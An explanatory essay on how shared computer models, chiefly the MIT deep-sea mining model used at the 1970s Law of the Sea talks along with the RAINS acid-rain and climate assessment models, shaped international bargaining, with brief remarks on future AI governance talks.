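# How shared analytical models shape international bargaining, with lessons for AI governance talks

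## What a shared model is and where negotiators have used one

A shared model is a computer model whose results two or more negotiating parties use as a common reference. Governments use one when an international deal depends on quantities that no delegate can look up, such as the profit a seabed mine will earn over 25 years, or the harm that one country's power stations will do to another's lakes. Delegates have relied on shared models in talks on the law of the sea, air pollution in Europe and climate change. Talks on artificial intelligence (AI) raise a similar difficulty because governments are arguing about the effects of systems that do not exist yet.

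Supporters credit shared models with ending deadlocks. The persistent worry is that a disputed guess will end up in a treaty because delegates received it as a computer's output. Both claims depend on how a model works, especially on which parts of it somebody chose.

### The parts of a model

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a model in its draft guidance as a "simplification of reality" that people build to gain insight into selected features of a system, so someone has to decide what to leave out. A computational model has inputs (the numbers a user enters), a structure (the equations that link them) and outputs (the numbers the model calculates).

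A model of deep-sea mining that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 1978 is a good example. It models a hypothetical mine that lifts nodules, metal-bearing lumps on the ocean floor, and ships them to a plant on land. Doelling (1978), in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, lists almost 200 inputs, including a water depth of 18,000 feet, a distance to port of 1,750 nautical miles and a nickel content of 1.5%. If a user enters a greater depth, the program calculates the new pumping power and pipe size, and then their cost. The outputs include yearly cash flows, taxes and several measures of profit.

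An assumption is any input value, scope choice, objective or structural rule that the modeller sets and that affects the results. Some are easy to miss because they do not look like disputed numbers. Manganese makes up 26.9% of the nodules in the MIT group's standard case, but the group counted no income from it because the simulated plant sells only nickel, copper and cobalt. A delegate who read only the final profit figure would not know that anyone had made that choice. Objectives can be just as easy to miss. IIASA, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, used cost-effectiveness to work out how European countries should divide their cuts in air pollution. A government that cared most about equal effort would have picked a different objective and got a different division from the same data.

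The baseline is the run of a model with its default assumptions, which users take as a starting point for comparing other runs. Doelling calls the defaults "a reasoned set of assumptions" about a typical operation. Readers can easily mistake the baseline results for a forecast because they appear first in every table.

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. At 10%, a dollar due in a year counts as 91 cents today. With a discount rate of r, a project's net present value is the sum, over every year t, of (income − costs) / (1 + r)^t. The internal rate of return (IRR) is the discount rate at which the net present value is zero. For the mine in the MIT baseline, changing only the discount rate lowered the net present value from $349 million at 8% to $36 million at 16%, and to a loss of $24 million at 20%. The IRR was 18.14%.

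Sensitivity analysis means changing one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. When the MIT group raised the capital cost from $495 million to $616 million, the internal rate of return fell from 18.14% to 15.01%. A 25% fall in the price of nickel lowered it more, by 5.36 percentage points, so a delegation with limited time to examine the inputs would do better to focus on metal prices than on construction costs.

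Tests that change one input at a time miss how inputs interact. In the MIT runs, a two-year delay before investment lowered the IRR by 1.13 points and a two-year delay after it lowered the IRR by 5.19, but the two delays together lowered it by 5.86 points, less than their sum of 6.32. That gap is small. The bigger omission is that these tests leave the equations unchanged, and an equation can be as debatable as a price. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying everything uncertain at once, including the equations.

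### What each side can accept

Each party compares a proposed deal with its alternative to agreement, which is what it expects to get if the talks fail. The agreement space is the range of deals that every party prefers to its own alternative. Suppose a mining company can earn 12% a year elsewhere, and a seabed authority will take any deal that brings it some income. If both believe the mine will return 18% before payments to the authority, they have about six percentage points of return to divide. If both believe it will return 10%, they have nothing to divide and nobody builds the mine. If the company believes 10% and the authority believes 18%, each has reason to think the other is bluffing, and trading concessions will not remove that suspicion.

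Negotiators sometimes map this space privately. Before talks on US military bases in the Philippines in 1978, a facilitator elicited the American team's preferences and its guesses about what the Philippine side wanted. Spector (1993), in *Supporting Negotiations*, recounts how the analysis then used both to rate whole packages of terms for each country. Spector distinguishes such models of the bargaining from models of the issue itself, which delegates use to test proposals and the assumptions behind them. The shared models in the seabed, air pollution and climate talks are all models of the issue, because they describe mines, emissions or energy systems and not the parties' priorities.

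Joint gains are changes to a deal that leave every party better off by its own judgement. They usually come from differences in what the parties care about. Lance Antrim, a member of the MIT group, describes an example in a collection edited by Nyhart (1985), *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*. Developing countries wanted high total payments over a mine's life and cared little about when the money came, while industrialised countries worried about a mine's income in its early years. A schedule with low payments early and higher ones later can suit both.

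In the same collection, J. D. Nyhart, who led the MIT group, and the lawyer Edward Dauer adopt a list of criteria for a good settlement, including that it capture all the available joint gains and deal "wisely" with uncertainty in the underlying science. A model can be very useful for finding joint gains while hiding that uncertainty from the negotiators.

### The cases

Delegates at the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS III, 1973 to 1982) used the MIT model to help settle what mining companies would pay the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The ISA has since revisited the question of payments with a newer MIT model that Kirchain, Roth and colleagues prepared for it (*Report to the International Seabed Authority*, 2019).

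European governments used RAINS, a model of acid rain that IIASA scientists conceived in 1983, to decide how far each country should cut its emissions. *Some lessons from the use of the RAINS model in international negotiations* (Amann, 2007) describes how the model combines data on economic activity, the cost of pollution controls, the movement of pollutants through the air and the sensitivity of ecosystems. IIASA, describing its own model in *The RAINS Model*, says it was central to the 1994 agreement in which 35 countries limited sulphur dioxide.

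Climate negotiators draw on integrated assessment models (IAMs), which link the economy, energy, land use and climate to compute emission pathways and their costs. The models' results reach governments through Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports and inform decisions under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) about how fast emissions should fall.

In future talks on limiting AI, governments could adopt common measures of what AI systems can do, or common forecasts, and use them the way the seabed delegates used an estimated rate of return. They could also consult an AI adviser, an AI system that helps a negotiator or mediator. Its assumptions may be much harder to list than the 200 inputs of a mining model.

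### Who builds the model and who controls it

Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, sets out conditions for using models productively in a dispute: all parties accept their use, understand them at some level, and feel some ownership of the process. Whether the parties can meet these conditions depends a good deal on where the model comes from.

Other parties are less likely to accept a model that one party builds. Gerhard Hafner, writing as a practitioner in the volume that Spector edited, recalls that at UNCLOS III the Americans tried to persuade developing countries with evidence about the continental shelf, the submerged edge of the continents. The evidence showed that most of those countries would find no resources on their own shelves and would gain more from narrow national zones and a wide international area. They rejected the argument and won broad national shelves.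 Hafner judges that these benefit only a few states, mostly industrialised ones. Distrust of a rival's figures was probably one reason for the rejection, though territory also has an appeal that no calculation would have removed.

A neutral body can commission or run the model instead. The ISA received its 2019 model this way, and IIASA is the designated modelling centre for the European air pollution convention and reports regularly to the negotiators. Nyhart and Dauer use the term "ordained model" for one that the parties accept at the outset, often from outside authors. They say such a model brings finality and efficiency, but warn that it fixes facts and interests at one moment when these may go on changing.

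Parties can also build a model jointly. In Nyhart and Dauer's account, building the model is the method of managing the conflict, and the process does not start by assuming that a factually "correct" set of inputs exists. Joint building is slower, and Samarasan's description of ordinary practice suggests why it is rare. In that practice, technicians from each delegation meet, try to agree on the models, and go home to advise their principals, who only then start to negotiate. Samarasan objects that technicians are no better than policy-makers at ignoring their own interests, so the procedure gives the results a "false aura of objectivity".

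Finally, there may be several rival models. At worst, each side brings its own and attacks the other's, which Samarasan describes with a borrowed phrase, "the battle of the printout". Researchers can also run rival models on the same question and publish the range of results, as the IPCC does with pathways from many integrated assessment models (IAMs).

A model built for one party can later become shared. The MIT mining model began as a publicly funded planning aid for the US government and became the conference's common reference after the US delegation made it available to everyone.

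### Learning or unexamined acceptance

When parties converge on a model's results, it is hard to tell from outside whether they have learned something true or accepted assumptions they did not examine. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four policy negotiations and concluded that a model that appears independent and credible can leave adversaries "convinced" to abandon an entrenched position without "conceding" to their opponents. This is as useful to delegates who need a respectable reason to move as it is to those who have changed their minds. Saltelli and colleagues go further and treat the request that a model supply consensus as more a symptom of a hard decision than a solution to it.

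Delegates can learn from a model and take parts of it on trust in the same negotiation. Antrim quotes a former American negotiator at UNCLOS III who credited the MIT study with showing developed countries that some of their economic fears were overblown, and developing countries that some of their political rhetoric would not bring them prosperity. Antrim also quotes Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed matters and complained in 1978 that delegates were adopting calculations based on "fictitious data" and had become spectators at a contest between experts. Engo was objecting to the growing influence of models in general. The two judgements are compatible, because a delegate could learn a great deal about nickel prices from the MIT model and still take the missing manganese income on trust.

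To help tell whether negotiators learned from a model or accepted it without examining it, one can check whether its results hold up against new data, whether rival models give similar results, and who could change its inputs.

The simplest way to check a model is to compare it with new data. EPA's *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices* includes, among the things to examine, how closely a model's output corresponds to observed conditions. Ten years of market prices are enough to check a 1978 assumption about the price of nickel. But negotiators sign before such data arrive, and for a climate pathway that runs to 2100, most of the evidence will come after they have retired. It also matters which result they rely on. A projected internal rate of return of 18.14% will almost certainly turn out wrong, but a finding that one payment scheme burdens poor mines more than another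 may hold at any plausible price.

Agreement between rival models is evidence of their accuracy only to the extent that they were developed independently. Doelling reports that the MIT group developed more than 75% of its cost estimates independently of the four big mining consortia. A match between the group's totals and the companies' own would therefore have been some evidence that both were accurate, though weaker because the consortia had reviewed earlier drafts.

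An outsider can usually find out who controls a model's inputs without waiting for future events. *Accessibility of computer-based simulation models in inherently conflict-laden negotiations* reports that in environmental policy, a technical analyst or a government agency usually runs the model, and negotiators cannot use it in real time. RAINS was more open, and according to IIASA's *Air pollution control for healthier environment*, negotiating teams without technical training quickly learned to use it to explore the costs and effects of proposed measures. But being able to query a model gives negotiators less power than being able to change its data or equations, and Saltelli points out in *Five lessons to improve how models serve society* that developers understand a model better than its users do. Access alone is therefore weak evidence of control. It is more informative to know whether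 a delegation that had reason to doubt an assumption changed it, saw what happened to the result, and could show the other side.

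## How a shared model can change what parties agree to

A shared model does not change what each side wants, but it can affect a deal by changing what delegates believe, which issues they spend their time on, and what they can defend to their own governments. Sebenius compared these effects to the work of a human mediator.

### The model as mediator

The most obvious effect is learning. A delegate who lowers the nickel price in a simulated mine and sees the rate of return fall learns something about mining without having to take an opponent's word for it. Climate simulators work the same way on a much larger scale. In En-ROADS, for instance, a user can set a carbon price and see what happens to energy prices and projected sea level rise. MIT Sloan counts nearly 500,000 users of En-ROADS and its sister model C-ROADS, including about 25,000 leaders. Those numbers measure reach and are only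 weak evidence that any negotiation went differently.

A model can also help delegates decide what to argue about. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, recommend that parties draw a decision tree together. The tree shows the available choices and the chance events that may follow, with a probability and a payoff on each branch. By varying the probabilities, negotiators may discover that an issue they have been fighting over does not affect which option is best, and drop it. But an issue with no variable in the model will never look important in the results. Delegates who relied on the MIT baseline, for example, could not have learned from its sensitivity tests that manganese sales mattered.

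Communication improves when delegates can ask about a model's inputs instead of each other's motives. The claim "Your fee would ruin us" is hard to answer, but another delegate can ask at what nickel price it would be true, and both sides can look up the answer. Nyhart and Samarasan expect joint model-building to expose unrealistic private assumptions and turn attention from positions to issues, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

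Delegates can find joint gains by running a package of terms through a model, seeing who does badly, and adjusting the terms. Nyhart and Samarasan describe a more direct method, in which two parties confide their preferences to a program called ONDINE. The program calculates the Pareto-optimal agreements, those in which neither party can do better except at the other's expense, so the parties can check whether their own deal could be improved. Nyhart and Samarasan acknowledge that parties may try to manipulate the program. Parties have less opportunity to manipulate a model of a mine, since it needs no information about what anyone wants, but delegates using one have to judge for themselves whether a different payment schedule is a gain.

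Sebenius's last role lets adversaries change position without appearing to give in. A delegate who drops a demand under pressure looks weak at home and invites further demands. Dropping it because an independent calculation showed that no mine could afford it does less damage, provided people at home also regard the calculation as independent. A wrong calculation can serve this purpose equally well.

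Sebenius thought that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. At UNCLOS III, a cash-flow calculation could help delegates choose a royalty rate, but not decide whether private companies should be mining the international seabed at all. In *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), Sebenius recounts how the conference reached a sophisticated agreement on the financial terms and how the United States then abruptly rejected the treaty. Antrim points out, in the collection that Nyhart edited, that the long American list of desired changes did not include those terms. The model had helped to settle them, and the United States rejected the treaty for other reasons.

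### Experts who already agree

Few delegates can check a model themselves, so they rely on people who can, and it matters a good deal whether those people agree. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, values, and a policy aim. He argued that governments turn to such networks when a problem is so technical that they are unsure where their own interests lie. As members take up posts in ministries and international bodies, national positions move closer together. His best-known case was the Mediterranean, where governments with little else in common adopted a joint plan against marine pollution in the 1970s. He found that support for the plan was strongest in countries where ecologists and their allies had gained influence over policy.

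When the same network builds a shared model and advises several delegations on how to read it, they can reach agreement much faster. But their agreement is then weaker evidence that the model is right, because advisers with the same training may make the same mistake. Haas's definition of such a network includes shared values as well as shared knowledge, and in a model those values become assumptions, such as the objective or the list of effects that count as costs. A government may then accept a value judgement that it would have rejected if someone had stated it openly.

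Governments may listen to experts whose advice already suits them, so it is hard to tell from a single case whether the experts changed a government's position. The better evidence for Haas comes from governments that reversed an earlier position after the experts gained influence, as Algeria did in the Mediterranean talks.

### Terms that depend on disagreement

Shared beliefs do not always help parties agree. In *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, Sebenius argues that parties can sometimes agree because they differ in their values, expectations, and attitudes to time and risk. A contingent term, whose content depends on a fact observed later, is the clearest way to use a difference in expectations.

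Suppose a mining company will pay a seabed authority 10 if metal prices are high in a given year, and nothing otherwise. The company puts the chance of high prices at 0.3, so it expects to pay 0.3 × 10 = 3. The authority puts the chance at 0.7, so it expects to receive 7. Both prefer this deal to a fixed fee of 5, because the company expects to save 2 and the authority expects to receive 2 more. Their combined expected gain is 10 times the difference between the two probabilities, so it shrinks as a shared model brings their forecasts closer together.

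| Company's estimate of the chance | Authority's estimate of the chance | Expected cost to company | Expected value to authority | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When both sides put the probability at 0.5, the contingent payment is worth 5, the same as the fixed fee. If each side would have signed only for the extra 2 it had expected, the model has prevented the deal.

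They may not have lost much. The contingent term produces no extra metal, and the company's savings come out of the authority's revenue. The term does give the parties a reason to sign, which is valuable in a stalled negotiation, but at least one of them has misjudged the odds and may want to reopen the terms later.

Converging beliefs can also make a deal possible. Suppose the company expects a mine to earn a profit of 40 before any fee, and the authority expects 100. The authority demands a fixed fee of 50, half the profit it expects. The company would lose 10 by accepting, so it refuses. If a shared model persuades both that the profit will be 70, the authority's half is 35, and the company can pay that and keep 35.

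A contingent term, such as a fee of half of whatever the mine earns, would also have broken this deadlock, and neither side would have had to change its mind. The company would expect to pay 20 and the authority would expect to receive 50. Shared models and contingent terms are therefore, to some extent, substitutes. But a contingent term must depend on a fact that both sides can observe while the deal is in force and that neither can manipulate. A published metal price meets these conditions fairly well, and a company's own statement of its profits meets them less well. The harm that today's emissions will do in 2100 can't be observed in time, which is one reason climate negotiators rely so heavily on models.

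Some gains from contingent terms remain when both sides share a forecast. If both put the chance of a good year at 0.5, a company that would go bankrupt paying 5 in a bad year still prefers to pay 10 in a good one, and an authority with income from many mines can wait for the money. Negotiators can also use the same equations without agreeing on a forecast. They run the model once with each side's assumed prices and check that each side would sign based on its own results.

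### Not knowing who will gain

Oran Young, a political scientist who studies international environmental agreements, argued that uncertainty about who will gain can make agreement easier. When governments negotiate a rule that will last for decades, they often cannot tell how it will affect them. Each then has a reason to choose a rule it could accept whatever its position turns out to be. Young called this a veil of uncertainty, a phrase from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan.

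Two countries are considering a rule that will give one of them a payoff of 12 and the other 4. Without the rule, each gets 6. If each thinks it has an even chance of being the winner, both expect 8 and both sign. But if a shared model identifies the winner before they sign, the country that would get 4 refuses. The rule still produces 16 in total, against 12 without it, so the winner could pay the other more than 2 to accept and still come out ahead. They would have to negotiate that payment, though, and this second negotiation may fail.

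Parties that agree on a principle for sharing costs before anyone calculates the shares may accept a result they would have opposed had they seen it first, but they may not keep to it. A government that learns the result is unfavorable to it may look for a way out, and it can do so by attacking the model.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Doubt about the danger itself works differently from doubt about who will gain. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied the first kind in the laboratory and reported their results in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the general design of such experiments. Each player in a group receives money and can spend part of it on imaginary cuts in emissions. If the group cuts too little and crosses a dangerous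 threshold, every player suffers a large loss.

Without a threshold, the game is a prisoners' dilemma, in which the group does best if everybody contributes but each player does better by holding back. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* explains why a threshold can change that. In a simple example with invented numbers, ten countries must make 50 units of cuts between them. Each unit costs the country that makes it 1, and if the total falls short, every country loses 15. If the others each make five units, a country that skips one of its own five saves 1 but loses 15. No country then has a reason to cheat, so the treaty needs no penalties.

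Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 40 and 60 units, with every point equally likely. Each country would have to make six units to rule out catastrophe. A country that skips one saves 1 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20, so its expected loss is only 15 / 20 = 0.75. It therefore skips the unit, and the others reason the same way, although the ten countries together lose 7.5 for each unit skipped. If the range runs only from 45 to 55, the expected loss from skipping a unit is 15 / 10 = 1.5, and cooperation holds. Cooperation fails when the range is wider than 15 units, because a country then expects to lose less than 1 by skipping a unit.

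Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the loss could be anything from 10 to 20, it still averages 15, so a country that goes below a known threshold can expect to end up worse off.

The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. In the 2012 experiments, fear of a known threshold made collective action almost certain, even when the impact of crossing it was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested whether there is a dividing line in the amount of uncertainty about the threshold. Their results strongly supported the prediction, and behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near that line. According to the later *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention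 of dangerous climate change*, players cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none, though usually too little to avoid the catastrophe.

If governments reason like these players, better modelling will help cooperation only when it narrows the range past a threshold. In the invented example, narrowing the range from 40 units to 20 does not change the outcome, but narrowing it from 16 to 14 makes the treaty hold. A chairman or scientist who wants a treaty has a reason to report a narrower range than the evidence supports, because a range that everyone believes can sustain cooperation even if it is wrong. The treaty would then be at risk if new research widened the range again.

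### Experiments with models in simulated negotiations

In *Taking Action to Reduce Waste* (2016), Czaika and Selin tested whether a model improves a negotiation. They used a role-play called the Cup Game, which 370 people played at 74 tables of five. The players represented a coffee retailer, a cup manufacturer, a recycler, a composter and a waste hauler, and had to settle five issues in a trial scheme for used paper cups. Each player had a private score for every option and was supposed to refuse any deal whose total fell below a set minimum. All five earned a bonus if the deal saved at least 110,000 pounds of carbon dioxide.

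Czaika and Selin gave the cup manufacturer at 39 tables a life cycle assessment, in this case a set of equations for calculating how much carbon dioxide each option would save. Players at the other 35 tables received the same data, divided among them, but no equations. The researchers counted an agreement as favourable if it was one of the twelve that saved the most carbon dioxide or the one with the highest combined score.

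| | Used the given model | Built their own | Used no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 32 | 27 | 15 |
| Average duration (minutes) | 45.8 | 46.8 | 51 |
| Favourable agreements | 25% | 44% | 27% |
| Average combined score | 716 | 719 | 682 |

Most of these differences are too small to rely on. Czaika and Selin compared averages or percentages in twelve ways, and only one difference was significant even at the lenient 10% level. In that comparison, tables that built a model reached favourable agreements more often than those that used the given one. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one such result in twelve. The gap in scores depends on a single table that used no model and scored zero because it was the only one that failed to agree. Without it, the average for tables with no model would be about 731, higher than for either of the other groups. Czaika and Selin did find that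 tables with a model varied much less in how long they took, which could matter to a chairman with a deadline.

Players at each table also chose whether to use a model. Seven tables ignored the one they received, and 27 of the 35 tables without one built their own, at least one of which contained a mistake. Players who built a model may have been better at the task anyway. Czaika and Selin found that players at tables with and without a model were equally comfortable with numbers, which rules out that explanation for the difference but not other differences between the players.

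How players used the model is more informative than the averages. They mostly used it together, either to test options while building a deal or to check a tentative one. Among the 26 tables whose method Czaika and Selin could document, only tables that tested options along the way reached the deal with the highest combined score. At a few tables, the cup manufacturer collected everyone's data and kept the results private. Across all the tables, however, manufacturers who held the model did not score better than those at tables without one.

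A simulation of policy-making gives stronger evidence that people learn from a model. *Model use in sustainability policy making* (Czaika and Selin, 2017) describes an experiment in which some participants used a system dynamics model, which tracks how quantities affect each other over time, and others used different aids to reach policy recommendations. Czaika's doctoral thesis (2015) reports that 13% of model users reached an outcome that they could not improve on one goal without losing on another, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Model users were also more likely to notice that wider access to electricity helped on every count (63% against 9%). Participants who only heard a presentation of the model's logic did nearly as well as those who used it. A good briefing may therefore give delegates most of the benefit, though it leaves them dependent on the person who gives it.

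### What student subjects can show about diplomats

Students often stand in for negotiators in such experiments, although the Cup Game also included working professionals. Czaika and Selin cite two earlier studies to support this. In one, students reached the same outcomes as experienced professionals, and in the other, students trained in negotiation performed about as well as professionals. These findings make it reasonable to use students to study how people trade issues against each other, or whether they notice a good option.

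The setting is a bigger problem than the age of the players. Czaika (2017) lists the weaknesses of the method as an artificial situation, a simplified context, and stand-ins for the real decision makers. Its strength is that researchers can run the same negotiation many times and change one thing, which nobody can do with a treaty conference. But a game that lasts under an hour leaves out much of what constrains diplomats, including instructions from the capital, a parliament that must ratify the result, and opponents they will face again next year. This matters most for a model's role in letting a party change position without conceding, because that role depends on an audience at home, and the players in the Cup Game had none.

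The threshold experiments apply more readily to governments because they test an argument about incentives that does not depend on who the players are. A government in the same position would have the same incentives, although it might be less sure than the players were about how much damage a catastrophe would do or whether other governments had understood the danger.

The researchers gave Cup Game players correct data and equations, and told players in the threshold games the true range. Cup Game players could still go wrong, because each held only part of the data and could pass it on inaccurately. Delegates can't be sure that a real model is correct, and neither set of experiments shows how people negotiate when the experts' own figures are in doubt.

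## Building a model that both sides accept, the seabed mining talks of the 1970s

Unlike the players in the Cup Game, delegates at UNCLOS III could not be sure of their data, because nobody had ever run a deep-sea mine and all cost and profit figures were estimates. They still agreed on a detailed schedule of what mining companies would pay, and writers on negotiation have since used the episode as an example of a computer model ending a deadlock.

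### Who should profit from the seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that governments treat the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the "common heritage of mankind" and use its minerals to benefit everyone, above all developing countries. *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation* (Kikugawa, 1999) traces the interest in these minerals to a book by John Mero, who estimated in 1965 that the Pacific alone held 1.66 trillion tons of nodules. Mero thought that industry could adapt existing equipment to mine them without major problems. Only the industrialised countries had any prospect of mining them.

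The idea of a common heritage settled very little about money. Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne point out in *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (2002) that the Convention never defines the term. The developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77, wanted a strong Authority that could mine the seabed itself. The industrialised countries preferred an office that did little more than register or license their companies. By 1978 the draft treaty combined elements of both proposals. A company would nominate two sites of equal value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining arm. The company would pay to mine the other.

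Governments disagreed about the form of payment as well as the amount. The United Nations' *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups* (1978) include explanations by Tommy Koh, the Singaporean ambassador who chaired the negotiating group on finance. India wanted each company to pay a lump sum of $60 million, known as a bonus, when it signed. The Soviet Union rejected any fee for the right to mine, arguing that a state is itself part of mankind, but accepted a production charge, which is a royalty on the value of the metal. The United States, Japan and the European Economic Community (EEC) wanted a smaller royalty plus a share of profits.

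A royalty brings the Authority money from the first year of production without anyone having to check the company's accounts, but the company owes it even in years when it loses money. With profit sharing, the company owes little when the mine does badly, but the Authority also receives little. To choose between them, delegates needed some idea of how profitable a mine would be.

### From a mine site to a rate of return

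J. D. Nyhart's team at MIT wrote a program to calculate this, starting from the mine site. In the baseline Doelling published, one ship lifts 3 million tons of dry nodules a year. Of the site, 80% is minable, the collector's path covers half of that ground, and the collector gathers 65% of the nodules in its path, so only 26% of the site's nodules reach the ship.

The program uses the site data to calculate what equipment the company needs, then calculates the costs from that equipment. For example, the number and size of the ore carriers depend on the distance to port and the depth of the harbour.

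| Part of the operation | Capital ($ million) | Yearly operating cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 96 | 21 |
| Transport | 55 | 15 |
| Processing on land | 342 | 65 |
| Total | 493 | about 100 |

Research costs another $50 million and prospecting $16 million, so the company spends about $560 million before it sells any metal. Almost 70% of the capital goes into an ordinary-looking plant on land. This mattered later, when governments argued about which profits the Authority could claim.

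Income depends on the metal content of the nodules. Three million short tons of nodules is 6 billion pounds. Nickel makes up 1.5% of that, and the plant recovers 95% of the nickel, which gives 85.5 million pounds. At $2 a pound, nickel brings in $171 million a year. The same calculation gives $53 million for copper and $35 million for cobalt, for a total of $258 million.

Next the program assigns every item to the year when it occurs. The first five years bring only costs, for research, exploration and construction. Production runs from year 6 to year 30, and each year income of $258 million less operating costs of $100 million leaves about $158 million. The program then subtracts interest and US corporate tax to get the yearly cash flow. It assumes that the company borrows half its money at 10% and pays tax at 48% after allowances for depreciation.

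The program then calculates the net present value of those 30 years of cash flow. A high discount rate lowers that value because a mine's costs come before its revenue.

| Discount rate | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net present value ($ million) | 349 | 145 | 36 | −24 | −59 |

The net present value crosses zero between 16% and 20%, so the IRR lies in that range. A straight line between those two points crosses zero at 16 + 4 × 36 / (36 + 24), or 18.4%. The real curve lies slightly below the line and crosses zero at 18.14%, according to the program.

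Nyhart's team ran more than 100 variations. Revenue affected the result most.

| Change from the baseline | IRR |
|---|---|
| None | 18.14% |
| Revenue 25% higher | 24.45% |
| Revenue 25% lower | 9.51% |
| Operating costs 25% higher | 15.07% |
| Combined nickel and copper content of 2.0% instead of 2.8% | 11.16% |
| No borrowing | 15.41% |
| Two-thirds of the money borrowed | 19.53% |

A 25% loss of revenue lowers the return by 8.63 points, while a gain of the same size raises it by only 6.31. Revenue depends largely on metal prices and ore quality, the factors a mining company can do least about. In the last two rows, the mine, ore and costs are the same, but the IRR still varies by four points depending on how the company finances the mine.

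### How an American model became common ground

US public money paid for the model. Nyhart's team published it under MIT's Sea Grant programme, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) supported. NOAA, the US Bureau of Mines, banks, other technical schools and the four mining consortia reviewed early drafts. After the US delegation made the model available to the conference, Quaker and Methodist groups following the talks arranged informal seminars where the MIT team explained it to delegates.

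The conference set up Koh's group in April 1978. Some members thought its task was impossible because governments were writing detailed financial terms for an industry that did not exist. They pointed to the huge cost overruns on the Alaska pipeline and in North Sea oil exploration. They wanted the treaty to state principles and leave the figures to later negotiations between the Authority and each company. The group decided to try for figures anyway and set up a panel of financial experts, open to any delegation.

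The experts immediately found that they needed common assumptions to compare proposals, and they agreed that the MIT study was the best available. By September Koh was also looking at a rival, the European Base Case, but he preferred the MIT model because it was much more detailed. He thought most members of the group, from both rich and poor countries, would agree that it gave the most reliable estimates.

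Developing countries had several reasons to accept a model from the other side's leading university. Nyhart's team had made most of its cost estimates independently of the mining companies, and the companies had then reviewed drafts, so neither camp could easily dismiss the figures as the other's invention. Anyone who doubted an input could find it in the published list and change it. The result probably helped too, because an IRR of 18% supported the Group of 77's argument that companies could afford substantial payments. If the baseline had been 10%, developing countries might have looked much harder at who had funded the model.

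Several delegations challenged the baseline assumption that nickel and copper together make up 2.8% of the nodules, saying that newer studies put the figure nearer 2.4%. Koh replied that metal prices were unusually low and might rise, which would raise revenue. That was a fair point, but the difference in metal content was significant. Linear interpolation between the MIT group's results for 2.8% and 2.0% suggests that a mine with 2.4% ore would earn a little under 15% before it paid the Authority anything. In September Koh listed several baseline assumptions that he had changed to suit his proposal, but the metal content was not among them.

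### Putting a price on each proposal

In May 1978 Koh used the MIT figures to explain the argument over profits. He rounded the company's yearly income to $260 million, then subtracted $100 million in operating costs and $56 million for a tenth of its initial costs, which it would recover over ten years. The remaining $104 million was the company's "net proceeds", its yearly profit for the purposes of the treaty.

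The industrialised countries said the Authority could tax only the part of a company's net proceeds that came from mining, the "attributable net proceeds", because the company earned most of the total by shipping and processing nodules under national jurisdiction. Estimates of that part ran from 20% to 100%. The lowest figure came from dividing the capital cost of mining by the total capital cost, which in the MIT baseline is $96 million out of $493 million, or 19%. The alternative method, which could draw on the same model, was to subtract the cost of transport and processing from the income and treat the rest as the value of the nodules. This could give as much as 60%.

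Koh then priced each government's proposal over 20 years of production.

| Proposal, May 1978 | Royalty | Authority's share of attributable net proceeds | Attributable part of net proceeds | Income to the Authority ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10% | 50%, later 60% | 100% | 1,600 |
| Norway | 3%, later 5% | 50%, later 80% | 50% | 1,050 |
| United States | 2% | 30% to 75%, depending on the return | 20% | 335 |
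| Japan | 0.75% | 25%, later 50% | 20% | 240 |
| EEC | 0.75% | 10% to 58%, depending on the return | 20% | 151 |

A delegate could not have told from the percentages alone that India was asking for more than ten times what the EEC was offering. Most of the gap came from the seemingly minor technical rule about attributable net proceeds.

The model was most useful for comparing the timing of payments. Leaving tax aside, a payment of $60 million on the first day of a project lowers its net present value by $60 million at any discount rate. At 16%, this turns the baseline mine's gain of $36 million into a loss of $24 million. For the same cost at that rate, the company could pay about $21 million in each of the first 20 years of production, or $425 million in total. If the Authority discounted the future at only 10%, the rate Nyhart's team used for society as a whole, those later payments would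 be worth about $112 million to it at the start, nearly twice the lump sum. Koh made this argument in September without the arithmetic, reporting that even a small bonus would noticeably lower the IRR and reduce the Authority's ability to collect far larger sums later.

Roger Fisher and William Ury made the bonus famous in *Getting to Yes* (1981). In their account, the Indian representative asked what the $60 million fee would do, learned that it would make mining almost impossible, and agreed to reconsider. The Americans, who had relied on figures from mining companies, learned from the same model that a company could afford some initial fee, and also changed their position. The UN reports are consistent with the account of India's shift, since India proposed the lump sum in May and Koh left it out in September. They give less support to the account of the American shift, because Koh wrote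 that the industrialised countries would not accept a bonus of any amount. The idea survived only as a fixed fee of $1 million a year, which a company could deduct from its royalty once production began.

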